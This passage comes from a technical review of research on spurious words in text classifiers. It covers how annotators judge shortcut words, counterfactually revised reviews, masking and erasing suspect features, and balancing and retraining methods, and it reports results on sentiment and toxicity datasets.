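The figure of 2.9 is also uncertain. To estimate the effect of adding the word, Frees and Pollack put it at the front of the review, where even a strong opinion word might have little influence. In tests with an invented effect for the word "artichoke", the procedure they later used for "love" estimated a true effect of 50 points as 37.5. When they replaced the linear output layer with a more complex one, they estimated a true effect of −25 points as about +25. They acknowledge that the reviews violate the overlap assumption,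 and that the same set-up overestimated effects on CivilComments by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

### Effects on the label that are not evidence

Bansal and Sharma want each word's influence on a classifier to match its actual effect on the label. Rather than use their estimates to sort words into two classes, they add altered copies of the training texts, whose labels change more often when the word's estimated effect is larger. Their example is a rating such as "8/10" inside a film review, which misleads a classifier when the rest of the review is negative but helps when the text is ambiguous. Like "delicious", the rating is fallible evidence specific to one kind of text.

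The estimated effect of a high rating was 52.5 points, while an ordinary BERT had learned an effect of 71.9 points. The table shows the results of deleting the ratings, training the classifier towards the estimated effect, and training it towards zero effect.

| Treatment of ratings | Accuracy, all reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 5.8% |
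| Ratings deleted | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| Trained towards the estimated effect | 89.4% | 15.3% |
| Trained towards zero effect | 89.3% | 33.3% |

Deleting the ratings lowered overall accuracy by ten points, which confirms that they are real evidence in this dataset. But training towards the estimated effect was hardly better overall than training towards zero, and it was worse on the reviews with a misleading rating. The estimate may have been too high, or the added texts may have been too few to remove the effect completely when the target was zero.

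A more basic problem is that the method estimated large effects in CivilComments for words that name groups, although naming a group is not abuse. It correctly dismissed the correlation between "guys" and toxicity, estimating an effect of only 0.1 points even though 58% of the comments containing the word in a balanced sample were toxic. It estimated an effect of 14.6 points for "racist", a word for which Bansal and Sharma had expected a high effect. But it also estimated 22.3 points for "gay" and 12.9 for "black".

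Some of this may be confounding that the method failed to remove. Bansal and Sharma suggest instead that the labellers were biased and called a comment toxic more readily when it contained one of these words. If so, "gay" does affect the label, and even a perfect estimate of its effect would class it as a genuine word, like "racist". Bansal and Sharma could recognise the result as a sign of bias only because they had decided beforehand that the word's effect should be zero.

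## How far can human judgement settle the matter?

Most of the success rates in the previous sections depend on people's opinions of individual words. A precision of 56% for a list of suspected shortcuts means that human annotators agreed that 56% of the words were shortcuts. If the annotators were wrong about "ambiance" or "staff", the precision is wrong too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answers to compare with, and that whether a word is a shortcut can be subjective and depend on its context.

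### Two ways to ask about a word

Wang and Culotta call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in labelling a sentence. Two annotators judged each word, and the paper cites 96% agreement as an example. They disagreed mainly when one knew slang or abbreviations that the other didn't, and a slang dictionary could often settle these cases. The table shows the annotators' judgements.

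| Dataset | Spurious | Genuine | Share spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90 | 174 | 34% |
| Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 54% |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 35% |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 62% |

All these words had large weights in a logistic regression, so in the annotators' view most of the strongest predictors of toxicity in the tweets were not evidence of it.

Two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

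κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators called 321 of the 713 words spurious, or 45%. Two people guessing in those proportions would agree on 0.45² + 0.55², or about 50.5% of the words. If the 96% agreement rate holds for all four datasets, kappa is about 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the two annotators applied the definition the same way, though they could still both be wrong about a word.

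Wang and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each word. The workers saw the word in several sample sentences and answered yes or no to whether it determined the sentiment in most of them. A "no" meant that the word was a shortcut. The instructions included a few example sentences with their shortcuts.

The workers' answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.72, meaning that roughly 72% of the variation in answers came from differences between words rather than between the people judging them. Wang and colleagues consider this good agreement. It is not directly comparable with the 96%, because it is a different measure and the workers judged different words. Wang and Culotta's annotators judged words with large weights, including obvious ones such as "wonderful". Many of the crowd workers' words had already been filtered to remove obvious genuine ones, so more of them were probably borderline.

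Wang and colleagues also checked whether five sample sentences were enough. They showed annotators every sentence containing each of 25 words, and the verdict matched the five-sentence verdict for 21 of the words (84%). They conclude that the smaller sample had no significant effect. With only 25 words, however, the true rate could be from about 64% to 95%.

The size of the sample matters most for words whose role varies. If a word determines the sentiment in 90% of its sentences, it will do so in at least three of five randomly chosen sentences more than 99% of the time, and the annotators will reach the right verdict. If it determines the sentiment in only 60% of its sentences, they will reach the wrong verdict from a sample of five about 32% of the time. Five sentences are therefore plenty for "terrible" but may not be enough for "joke".

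The wording of the question could also change the answer. The phrase "all else being equal" can lead people to imagine two sentences that differ in one word, as in the replacement test. Someone asked whether "delicious" determines the sentiment of "The pasta was delicious and the service was wonderful" could fairly answer no, because the sentence would still be favourable without it. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by telling workers to answer yes if the word was "a determining factor", which allows for more than one such factor.

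### Topic words, weak evidence and a simple "no"

The crowd workers confirmed "staff", "tastes", "ambiance", "patio" and "burgers" as shortcuts in Yelp reviews. They seem right about most of these words. "Staff" names a topic, and changing "the staff were rude" to "the owners were rude" doesn't change the complaint. "Tastes" often introduces an opinion, but the opinion itself is in the next words, as in "tastes fresh" or "tastes like cardboard".

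"Ambiance" is more doubtful. "This place has ambiance" is praise, and a diner who disliked the room might be more likely to complain about the noise. But "the ambiance was awful" is a complaint, so the word is only weak evidence, and other words can easily override it. A classifier could reasonably give it a small positive weight, but the yes-or-no question groups it with "staff", which should get no weight.

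"Staff" and "patio" also show that a word can belong to a domain without being evidence. They are as typical of restaurant reviews as "delicious" is, and all three would be rare in reviews of kettles. To find genuine words that are domain-specific, a developer would have to ask whether a word helps to determine the verdict and whether it does so mainly in this domain, but Wang and colleagues asked only the first question.

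Another confirmed shortcut, "cannot", is a negation like "not", which Chew and colleagues' judges also accepted as spurious. Changing "I cannot recommend this place" to "I can recommend this place" reverses the sentiment, so "cannot" is genuine by the replacement test. But a worker might also see it in "I cannot wait to go back" and decide that it doesn't determine the sentiment by itself. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, the word can be necessary without being sufficient, a distinction that a worker can't express with a yes or no answer.

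Wang and colleagues tried adding "unsure" as a third answer, but most annotators didn't use it. They may have been confident, or seen no reason to hesitate over a small paid task. It might be more informative to ask annotators in how many of the five sentences replacing the word would change the verdict, and whether the word was favourable or unfavourable in each. "Staff" might score zero, "ambiance" one and "delicious" four. "Joke" could also score four, but with two favourable uses and two unfavourable ones, so a developer would know not to give it a single weight.

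### Why a general word list is no substitute

Published lists of opinion words would be cheaper than new annotations. Wang and Culotta tested their combined list of 7,802 opinion words by training classifiers that could use only those words. They scored 0.776 on film reviews, 0.636 on Kindle reviews and 0.592 on toxic comments. According to the paper, these scores were about 0.05 to 0.2 lower than those of classifiers from which the researchers had removed words their method classified as spurious.

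The list lacked domain-specific words such as "typo" and couldn't allow for words like "joke". Sentiment is also a poor guide to toxicity, because a word such as "unhappy" is negative but not abusive.

A list for each domain could include "typo", but someone would have to read reviews from that domain to compile it, and the general list was supposed to save that work. The general list is most reliable for words like "terrible", about which there is already little doubt.

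### Slurs, insults and the names of groups

Words in abusive posts are harder for annotators to judge, because the same word can be an attack from one person and harmless from another. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) therefore asked annotators whether each token was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority identity. The two answers together give four categories. They call tokens that may be real evidence of hate speech "authentic".

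| | Refers to a minority identity | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | slurs, including reclaimed ones | swear words, "kill", "idiots" |
| Spurious | "muslim", "woman", "LGBT" | "people", "country", "RT" (for "retweet") |

The posts came from Reddit, Twitter, the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Ramponi and Tonelli chose datasets whose creators had avoided searching for posts by keyword, which reduces one source of spurious correlations. They calculated the pointwise mutual information between each token and the hateful class on each platform, then rescaled and averaged the results. They gave the 200 highest-ranking tokens to two annotators. The annotators, who both had a background in linguistics and had worked on hate speech with non-governmental organisations, saw five posts for each token.

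Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 at first and 0.83 after discussing their disagreements. Both figures are lower than the 0.92 estimated for Wang and Culotta's annotators, but this task was harder, with four possible categories and many tokens that were only fragments of words. Some disagreements were mistakes, while others came from differences in how the annotators understood a term. Ramponi and Tonelli published the unresolved cases with both answers, so other researchers can see where the boundary is uncertain.

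Part of the uncertainty comes from the definition of "authentic", which covers tokens that may convey hate or profanity and tokens otherwise often associated with hateful contexts. The statistics had already measured this association, so the second part of the definition doesn't help separate evidence from correlation. People often use "racist" to condemn racism, yet it counts as authentic, while "illegal" counts as spurious even though some posts use it as a hostile name for migrants.

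Reclaimed slurs are words that members of an insulted group use among themselves without hostility. Ramponi and Tonelli class them as authentic, presumably because other people use the same words to attack. Both uses occur in real data, and the annotation of the Reddit dataset included a separate label for slurs in posts that were not hateful. A single judgement about the word can't distinguish the two uses, so a classifier that follows it may flag harmless posts by the people it should protect.

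To test the categories, Ramponi and Tonelli trained BERT on posts from one platform and tested it on the other three. In some runs they masked the spurious tokens in the training posts by replacing each one with a special token. They measured macro F1 and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless posts mentioning an identity term that were classified as hateful. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations of training and test platform.

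| Training posts | Macro F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Spurious identity terms masked | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other spurious tokens masked | 63.9 | 23.2% |

Masking the identity terms halved the false alarms, so the annotators had picked out words that were causing errors. But it also lowered F1 in 11 of the 12 combinations, which suggests that these terms had helped the model recognise hate speech even on platforms where it hadn't been trained.

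The definition of hate speech may explain this. Ramponi and Tonelli define it as an attack on a protected group, or on someone for belonging to one, and they don't count attacks on political groups as hateful. Replacing the name of a religion with the name of a political party in a hostile post changes the correct label. By the replacement test, the religion's name is genuine evidence in that post, although it would be irrelevant in a friendly one. Calling the name spurious therefore partly expresses the view that it is unfair for a classifier to treat the mention of a group as a sign of hatred.

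Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, made part of this judgement before they looked at any results. They define an artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but would not in an ideal sample of the task. When they searched for artifacts in a BERT model that detects abusive tweets, they excluded every word in a published hate speech lexicon because they considered such words real indicators of toxicity.

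One of their methods then returned "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is" as the most influential tokens for the model's mistakes. Masking "white" in tweets that contained it changed 33.3% of the predictions, and masking "you" changed 13.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. The model clearly relied on "white" and "you", but it's less clear that both are spurious. "White trash" is an insult even though "white" alone is not, and people often address an insult to "you".

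Because the search excluded the lexicon, it also could not detect whether the model relied too heavily on a listed slur. Such over-reliance is a real risk in datasets collected by searching for slurs.

### Asking people to mark or rewrite the text

Annotators who work on individual texts can judge each use of a word separately. In a method that Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko introduced in 2007, annotators highlight the passages, called rationales, that show why a text has its label. An annotator can highlight "joke" in one review and ignore it in the next. The researchers then delete the highlighted passages to create a "contrast" document, and train a classifier to distinguish the original from its contrast. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, consider highlights easier to collect than rewritten texts, but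 say it is less clear how to use them with neural networks, which do not neatly separate features.

Kaushik and colleagues instead had crowd workers rewrite film reviews from IMDb so that the opposite label applied. Each revision had to be coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each of 2,500 reviews, spending about five minutes and earning $0.65 per revision. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions, mostly because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. The final dataset pairs each of 2,440 reviews with one revision.

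This procedure can break a spurious correlation even if nobody has identified the word. Suppose "horror" occurs in 100 reviews, 70 of them negative. Workers who reverse the verdict have no reason to change the film's genre, so the revised copies also contain "horror", but 70 of them are positive and 30 negative. In the combined data, the word occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts the label. Kaushik and colleagues found that "horror" and "romantic" had large weights in linear models trained on the original or the revised reviews alone, but training on both sets removed the association.

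The table shows accuracy for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that gives each word one weight.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

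After training on original reviews, the SVM did no better than chance on the revised ones, while BERT's accuracy fell by only about five percentage points. Kaushik and colleagues also tested five kinds of model in new domains (Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews), and training on a mix of original and revised reviews gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For example, BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews was 89.4% with the mixed reviews and 85.3% with the same number of original ones.

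The edits are less useful as a list of genuine words. The researchers measured agreement between two workers by dividing the number of positions both had edited by the number either had edited. The average was only 25.5%, with 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest ones. A long review offers many ways to reverse its verdict, so two workers could edit different words without disagreeing about what the review meant. Each revision therefore shows one set of changes that was enough, and leaves out other words that also mattered.

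Some genuine words stay in place when a worker reverses a review's sentiment. One worker reversed a sentence about the hidden world of Atlantis by changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". BERT may learn how "supposed to be" changes the sentence's meaning. But for an SVM that only counts words, "fantastic" appears once with each label, as "horror" does, so this pair of reviews provides no evidence that "fantastic" is praise. The same would happen to "delicious" if a worker wrote that the pasta "would have been delicious if it had been warm".

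An edit to a word doesn't prove that the word is genuine evidence. When workers turned positive reviews into negative ones, they removed and inserted "movie" and "film" more often than any other words, probably because they were rewriting whole phrases around them.

Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited passages from the training reviews and trained models on the rest. On complete original reviews, the SVM still scored 57.8% and BERT scored 49.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The SVM's result suggests that the unedited words contained some information about the label, which could have come from spurious words such as "horror" or from leftover praise such as "fantastic".

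The evidence for sentence pairs is less favourable to this approach. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding SNLI pairs edited by crowd workers to the training data helped models on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary new pairs. The edited pairs could also make models less robust on especially challenging examples. If workers need about as long to edit a pair as to write one, edited pairs have no obvious advantage as training data. The paper still supports using expert edits to build test sets, where an expert can target a particular weakness.

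Kaushik and colleagues' own results for SNLI were also mixed. They trained BERT on 8,300 pairs that were either all original or mostly edited. On ordinary test pairs, its accuracy was 77.8% with the original training pairs and 73.5% with the mostly edited ones. On test pairs in which workers had edited the first sentence, the figures were 44.6% and 64.6%. Training on the edits made the model rely more on both sentences.

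### When the task itself is in dispute

People can also disagree about a word because they have different tasks in mind, for example when the text of a film review includes a rating such as "8/10". Kaushik and colleagues list changing the rating, such as from "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", among the eight common types of edit their workers made. These workers treated the rating as part of the reviewer's verdict. Bansal and Sharma likewise estimated that a high rating has a large effect on the label.

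Pezeshkpour and colleagues class ratings as an artifact because they assume the task is to infer sentiment from ordinary prose. In 100 test reviews that contained a rating, deleting it changed 9% of their model's predictions, and replacing it with the opposite rating (10 minus the original) changed 34%. Bansal and Sharma would expect a good model to respond to such changes, while Pezeshkpour and colleagues count the response as a fault. More annotators would not resolve this disagreement, because someone has to decide first whether the classifier may use ratings.

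### Finding a shortcut without being given a suspect

In the word judgements described above, people assessed only words that researchers had already selected. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether people could find the shortcuts themselves. They planted artifacts in film reviews, for example by inserting one of six neutral adjectives into positive training reviews. Other versions used common first names or pronouns. In the test reviews, the planted words no longer indicated the label.

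Nine graduate students with experience of similar models took part. For each task, a student saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified, along with one of three kinds of explanation, and tried to name the artifact. The students could also type in their own texts to see how the model classified them.

| Explanation shown | Correct artifacts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Training reviews that influenced the prediction most | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
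| Important words in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
| Important words in the influential training reviews | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Even with the most helpful explanation, the students found fewer than half of the artifacts, and those who saw only whole training reviews mostly gave up early. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants. But the planted words effectively determined the training labels, and a natural correlation like the one for "Spielberg" is weaker, so it is probably harder to notice.

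Language models can do some of this work, as they did for Ravuru and Srivastava and for Cheng and colleagues, but both teams still checked the output.

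## What happens when suspected words are removed or discounted?

Removing a word can help test whether it is spurious or real evidence. If "Spielberg" is spurious, a classifier should do about as well without it at predicting reviewers' verdicts, and better on negative reviews of his films. If "delicious" is real evidence, the classifier should do worse on restaurant reviews without it. The results are harder to interpret than these predictions suggest, because they also depend on which texts the researchers test and what the classifier learns to use instead.

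### Gains for one group, losses for another

Wang and Culotta removed the most predictive words in each dataset from a logistic regression one at a time, starting with those their word classifier scored as most likely to be spurious. They tracked the AUC for classifying sentences rather than words. On the minority group, where spurious words lead to wrong predictions, the AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 for Kindle reviews, then levelled off. It fell by about 20 points on the majority group in both datasets, and fell gradually on the two groups combined.

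The combined score fell because the majority group was larger. The arithmetic is simplest with accuracy, which averages over groups in a way that AUC does not:

overall change = minority share × gain − majority share × loss

If removing a word raises accuracy by 30 points on the minority and lowers it by 20 on the other texts, average accuracy improves only if the minority makes up more than 40% of the texts. In the invented film reviews, five of the 50 that mention Spielberg belong to the minority. With the same gain and loss, removing his name would lower accuracy on those 50 reviews by 15 points (0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 20 = −15). A developer who expects Spielberg's next films to be as popular as his earlier ones, and who cares only about average accuracy, should keep the name. The reason to remove it is that his next films may be less popular or, for words such as the names of ethnic groups,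 that the errors are unfair.

In the toxicity experiments, removing suspect words raised accuracy on the minority group by up to 20 points for comments and 30 for tweets. However, this group contained only harmless texts with a suspect word, and a classifier can improve on those just by calling fewer texts toxic.

A gain on the minority group doesn't prove that the removed words were spurious, because even "delicious" misleads in some texts, and removing it would help on those texts. Wang and Culotta's comparison with a random order is better evidence. On film reviews, removing words in the ranked order worked much better than removing strong predictors at random, presumably because a random order also discards words like "boring", which the classifier needs in order to outweigh "Spielberg".

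### Masking words that people had confirmed

Wang and colleagues masked shortcuts in BERT's training texts, its test texts or both. They masked only words that annotators had confirmed as shortcuts, so the results don't show what would happen if a developer masked the whole automatic list. For film reviews, annotators had not confirmed most of the words on that list.

The table gives accuracy, in percent, when the model moves to a new domain.

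| Training → test | No masking | Test texts only | Training texts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
| SST-2 → Electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
| Kitchen → SST-2 | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen → Electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
| Electronics → SST-2 | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics → Kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 |

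Masking the training texts helped in four of the six cases and hurt in one, with an average gain of about half a point. The two largest gains came when a model trained on product reviews was tested on film reviews. Masking only the test texts made almost no difference there, which is unsurprising because film reviews rarely mention Pyrex. Retraining without "Pyrex" may help because the model has to rely more on praise that also appears in film reviews. But the paper doesn't report variation between runs, and several of these differences are small enough to be chance.

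For the kitchen reviews, masking the training texts did not change accuracy on reviews containing a shortcut, which stayed at 99.15%. The retrained model corrected 24% of the original model's errors on these reviews (the table prints 0.24, apparently as a proportion). Since accuracy did not change, it must have made about as many new errors on other reviews in the set. Retraining without masking also changes some of a model's errors, so masking may not account for all of the 24%.

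The trade-off was larger when BERT classified biographies as belonging to surgeons or other physicians. The shortcuts in this task were gendered words such as "she" and "mr".

| Masking | Men | Women | Gap (points) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02% | 99.50% | 5.48 | 97.46% |
| Test texts only | 92.28% | 96.36% | 4.08 | 94.84% |
| Training texts only | 93.26% | 92.40% | 0.86 | 92.66% |
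| Both | 94.46% | 99.06% | 4.60 | 97.34% |

Masking gendered words in the training texts alone almost closed the accuracy gap between women and men, but mainly by lowering accuracy for women by seven points. Accuracy for men also fell slightly. One likely reason for these drops is that the model was fine-tuned on texts without gendered words and then tested on texts that contained them. When the words were masked in both the training and test texts, accuracy returned almost to its original level, so the classifier evidently didn't need them. Most of the gap also returned, perhaps because other words still revealed a person's gender or because the men's biographies were harder to classify.

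Accuracy by gender is also a poor measure of the harm. The shortcut hurts female surgeons and male physicians, who are rare in this dataset. Accuracy for women mostly reflects female physicians, whom the shortcut helps.

### Why losing a redundant word can still hurt

Removing a word can lower a model's accuracy even when the word adds no information beyond the rest of the text. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved that this can happen when a model has more features than training examples.

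Their simplest case has two genuine features, z₁ and z₂, and a spurious feature s that the genuine ones fully determine:

correct output: y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

spurious feature: s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the weights are 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂, and their squares sum to 4. With s, z₁ and s can each have a weight of 1, which lowers the sum to 2.

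The second model has learned nothing directly about z₂ either, because z₂ didn't vary in the training data. But s contains αz₂, so the model in effect gives z₂ a weight of α. The true weight is 2. If α is 2, the model weights z₂ correctly, and removing s makes it worse. If α is −2, the weight is further from the true value than the zero weight of a model that ignores z₂, so removing s helps. In this example, removing s does harm whenever α is between 0 and 4.

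For film reviews, z₁ might represent common praise such as "gripping" and z₂ praise that never appears in the training reviews. If Spielberg's name tends to accompany both kinds, the classifier can use it in place of the words it hasn't learned. This advantage should shrink as the training set grows and covers more words. Khani and Liang saw it shrink in an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits.

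They also proved that removing a spurious feature may not help even when the dataset is balanced, meaning that the feature and the label are unrelated, because the result also depends on the other features. In an example with two spurious features, removing one raised the weight of the other from 2/3 to 1. Similarly, a classifier that can no longer see "Spielberg" might rely more on the titles of his films. The same effect could explain why the gap in the biographies remained after "she" and "mr" were masked.

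To test the theory on text, Khani and Liang used Wikipedia comments that contained at least one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Chinese". They trained a logistic regression on 500 labelled comments, once with the terms in place and once with a special token instead. Removing the terms lowered average accuracy only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but accuracy on comments containing "gay" changed much more. It rose by 19 points on harmless comments and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. The classifier had been identifying many attacks on gay people partly by relying on the word "gay".

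Removal did make accuracy more even across groups. The gap between the identity terms with the highest and lowest accuracy narrowed from 20.5 points to 1.8 among harmless comments, and from 70.1 to 28.4 among toxic ones. If someone replaced the identity term in each comment with whichever one most misled the original classifier, that classifier's accuracy would be 74.9%, while the classifier without the terms would stay at 89.0%.

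To recover the lost accuracy, Khani and Liang had the original classifier label extra comments and trained the second one on those labels as well, still without the identity terms. Accuracy rose only to 89.6%. They attribute part of the remaining loss to the data. Some comments are toxic when they are about one group but would not be about another, so the identity term is real evidence of toxicity. Biased annotators also labelled plain statements that a user is gay as toxic. A classifier without the identity terms can't reproduce either kind of label, although only the first kind is worth reproducing.

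### Erasing words that work in combination

A necessary word such as "not" poses a different problem, because it changes the meaning of the words around it. Joshi and colleagues compared removing a necessary feature with removing an irrelevant one. The necessary feature was the share of words that two MultiNLI sentences have in common, and the irrelevant one was a pair of exclamation marks planted in the data. They first balanced the training pairs so that neither feature predicted the label, then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large.

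The method erases the features from the model's internal representation and leaves the text unchanged. It finds a direction in the representation that lets a simple classifier tell whether a feature is present, removes the variation along that direction, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, most of the information about shared words was gone, and accuracy fell sharply on the worst-affected group, such as sentence pairs that share many words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Erasing information about exclamation marks had no significant effect on accuracy.

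This happens because a model can't represent "not good" properly without representing "not". Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar loss in 2026 when they used LEACE, a newer erasure method, to erase the patterns their rewording test had confirmed, including negation and shared words. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell by about 15 points.

### Penalizing the vocabulary of one source

A gentler approach leaves a suspect word in the text and discourages the model from relying on it. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) did this in *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection*, for a model trained with labelled posts from one collection (the source) and only unlabelled posts from another (the target).

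They first train a logistic regression to tell which collection a post comes from, and keep the 750 words that most strongly indicate the source. After each pass through the training data, they list the 250 words that contribute most to BERT's predictions of each class. A word on both lists is typical of the source and important to the model. In the next pass, training minimizes

classification loss + λ × Σ (importance score of penalized word)²

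where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The lists change from pass to pass, because the model may turn to new words once it stops relying on the old ones.

Macro F1 on the target, averaged over six pairs drawn from three collections, rose from 58.1 to 60.5. Penalizing a ready-made list of identity terms gave 59.9, though most of that gain came from one pair. Penalizing words only because their frequencies differed between the collections gave 57.9, slightly worse than no penalty. So differences in vocabulary alone were a poor guide to which words to penalize, and the model's reliance on a word added useful information.

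It is less clear that the penalized words were spurious. One of the collections contains many sexist tweets about women in sport, and the method correctly penalized "football" and "commentary" there. But it also penalized "harassment" and "oppressive", which may reflect a tweet's content, and in another collection it penalized a slur for lesbians. None of the steps tests whether a word helps to determine the label. If the source were restaurant reviews and the target kettle reviews, "delicious" would be on both lists and the method would penalize it.

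That might do no harm on the target. Any harm would appear on the source, where average F1 fell from 71.3 to 69.1. Some of this fall may be due to the adapted models' extra training on unlabelled target posts, which the comparison model did not have. A developer who will use the classifier only on the target can accept the loss, but one who needs it on both would have to weigh a gain of 2.4 points on the target against a loss of 2.2 on the source.

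### Keeping the word and breaking its correlation

Other methods leave suspect words in the text. Chew and colleagues limit how far fine-tuning can change a model. Other methods change the training data so that a suspect word stops predicting the label. The simplest is balancing. With the 50 invented Spielberg reviews, a developer would keep all five negative ones and five of the 45 positive ones. The name would then occur equally often with each label, but the developer would lose 40 reviews. Giving each negative review nine times as much weight has a similar effect without discarding any.

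For a classifier that only counts words, balancing is little better than removal if the word was genuine evidence. A logistic regression trained on six negative and six positive reviews with "delicious" would give the word about zero weight. BERT can learn from the same reviews that "was delicious" is praise and "looked delicious but had no taste" is not, though 12 reviews are very few to learn from.

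Joshi and colleagues explain that balancing can help with both irrelevant and necessary words, but for different reasons. Balancing an irrelevant word restores the independence that the data would have had without the bias. A necessary word has no such independence to restore, but balancing it trains the model more on uncommon combinations such as double negatives.

Their experiment suggests that the second kind of help is limited. They balanced the labels within two groups of sentence pairs, those with many shared words and those with few, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. Models trained on pairs with many shared words did badly on pairs with few, especially where the second sentence followed from the first, although shared words had never predicted the label in training. This may be because the groups require different knowledge: a pair with many shared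 words may only require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while a pair with few may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. When the researchers repeated the test with the planted exclamation marks, accuracy hardly depended on the group.

Balancing also affected how the model represented each feature differently. Joshi and colleagues scored how easily a simple classifier could detect each feature in the model's internal representations. The score for the exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2, so the model had largely stopped representing them, while the score for shared words went from 3.5 to 3.6. A model trained on balanced data can therefore still represent "not" and use it together with other words, as a good classifier should. Two other debiasing methods, which give less weight to examples that the shortcut makes easy, barely changed the score for the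 exclamation marks (42.9 and 48.5).

Balancing requires a list of suspected words. The workers who rewrote film reviews for Kaushik and colleagues broke correlations without one, but each review took them several minutes. Wang and Culotta (2020) automated the rewriting in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*. In their Kindle reviews, "free" predicted a negative label because readers often complained about free books. Their program turns a negative review that calls a free book boring into a positive one that calls it interesting. Doing this for every review containing "free" would balance the word, just as the workers' revisions balanced "horror".

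The program has to find the genuine words rather than the spurious ones. It looks for two texts with opposite labels that are nearly identical except for one strongly predictive word in each, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". If the similarity of the contexts is above 0.95, it treats the word as genuine. It then looks up antonyms of the genuine words in a dictionary and keeps those whose weights in the original classifier have the opposite sign. Finally, it replaces every genuine word in the text with an antonym and reverses the label.

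A logistic regression trained on the original texts lost 10 to 37 percentage points of accuracy on test texts whose sentiment people had reversed by hand. Adding the generated texts to the training data raised accuracy on these test texts by 12 to 25 points. When people supplied about 50 genuine words themselves, the result was comparable to training with 1,700 reviews that people had rewritten. These gains are large, but the generated texts resemble the test texts because both are reviews with reversed opinion words. The results therefore don't show how much the classifier would improve on ordinary reviews from a new domain.

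The workers sometimes left a genuine word such as "fantastic" in place, and the program can do the same. Wang and Culotta report that its matching is precise but misses many genuine words. If it recognizes "excellent" but not "delicious", it turns a review that praises delicious pasta and excellent service into a "negative" review with delicious pasta and terrible service, and the classifier learns to ignore "delicious".

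### Retraining only the last layer

Developers need less balanced data if they use it only to retrain the model's output layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced this method as deep feature reweighting. A developer fine-tunes a model in the usual way, freezes everything except the output layer, and retrains that layer on balanced groups. The retrained layer is a logistic regression on the outputs of the frozen layers. The method assumes that the model has already learned the genuine evidence along with the shortcuts and only weights them badly.

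Forming the groups normally requires someone to label each text for the suspect attribute. Ravuru and Srivastava replaced those labels with rules that UNMASK generated. For each rule, they divided the texts by class label and by whether the rule's pattern was present, cut the groups to equal size and pooled them. On CivilComments, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 58.97% to 71.84%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%. They cite 70.1% for the original method with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic rules did at least as well.

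They also tested a method called SCER. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, change how the whole model represents texts, not only its output layer. They average the model's internal numbers over each group and calculate two kinds of difference. In film reviews, the spurious direction would be the difference between positive reviews with and without "Spielberg", and likewise for negative ones. The core direction would be the difference between positive and negative reviews that both mention him, or that both don't. Training then minimizes

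worst-group loss + λ₁ × reliance on the spurious direction − λ₂ × reliance on the core direction

On a benchmark of bird photographs, SCER reached 91.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training and 90.3% for the best of the other methods Park and colleagues list. The next table shows SCER's results on comments from Ravuru and Srivastava's own runs. "Product of experts" trains a small model on the suspect patterns alone and combines its predictions with the main model's during training, so the main model gains little by learning those patterns too.

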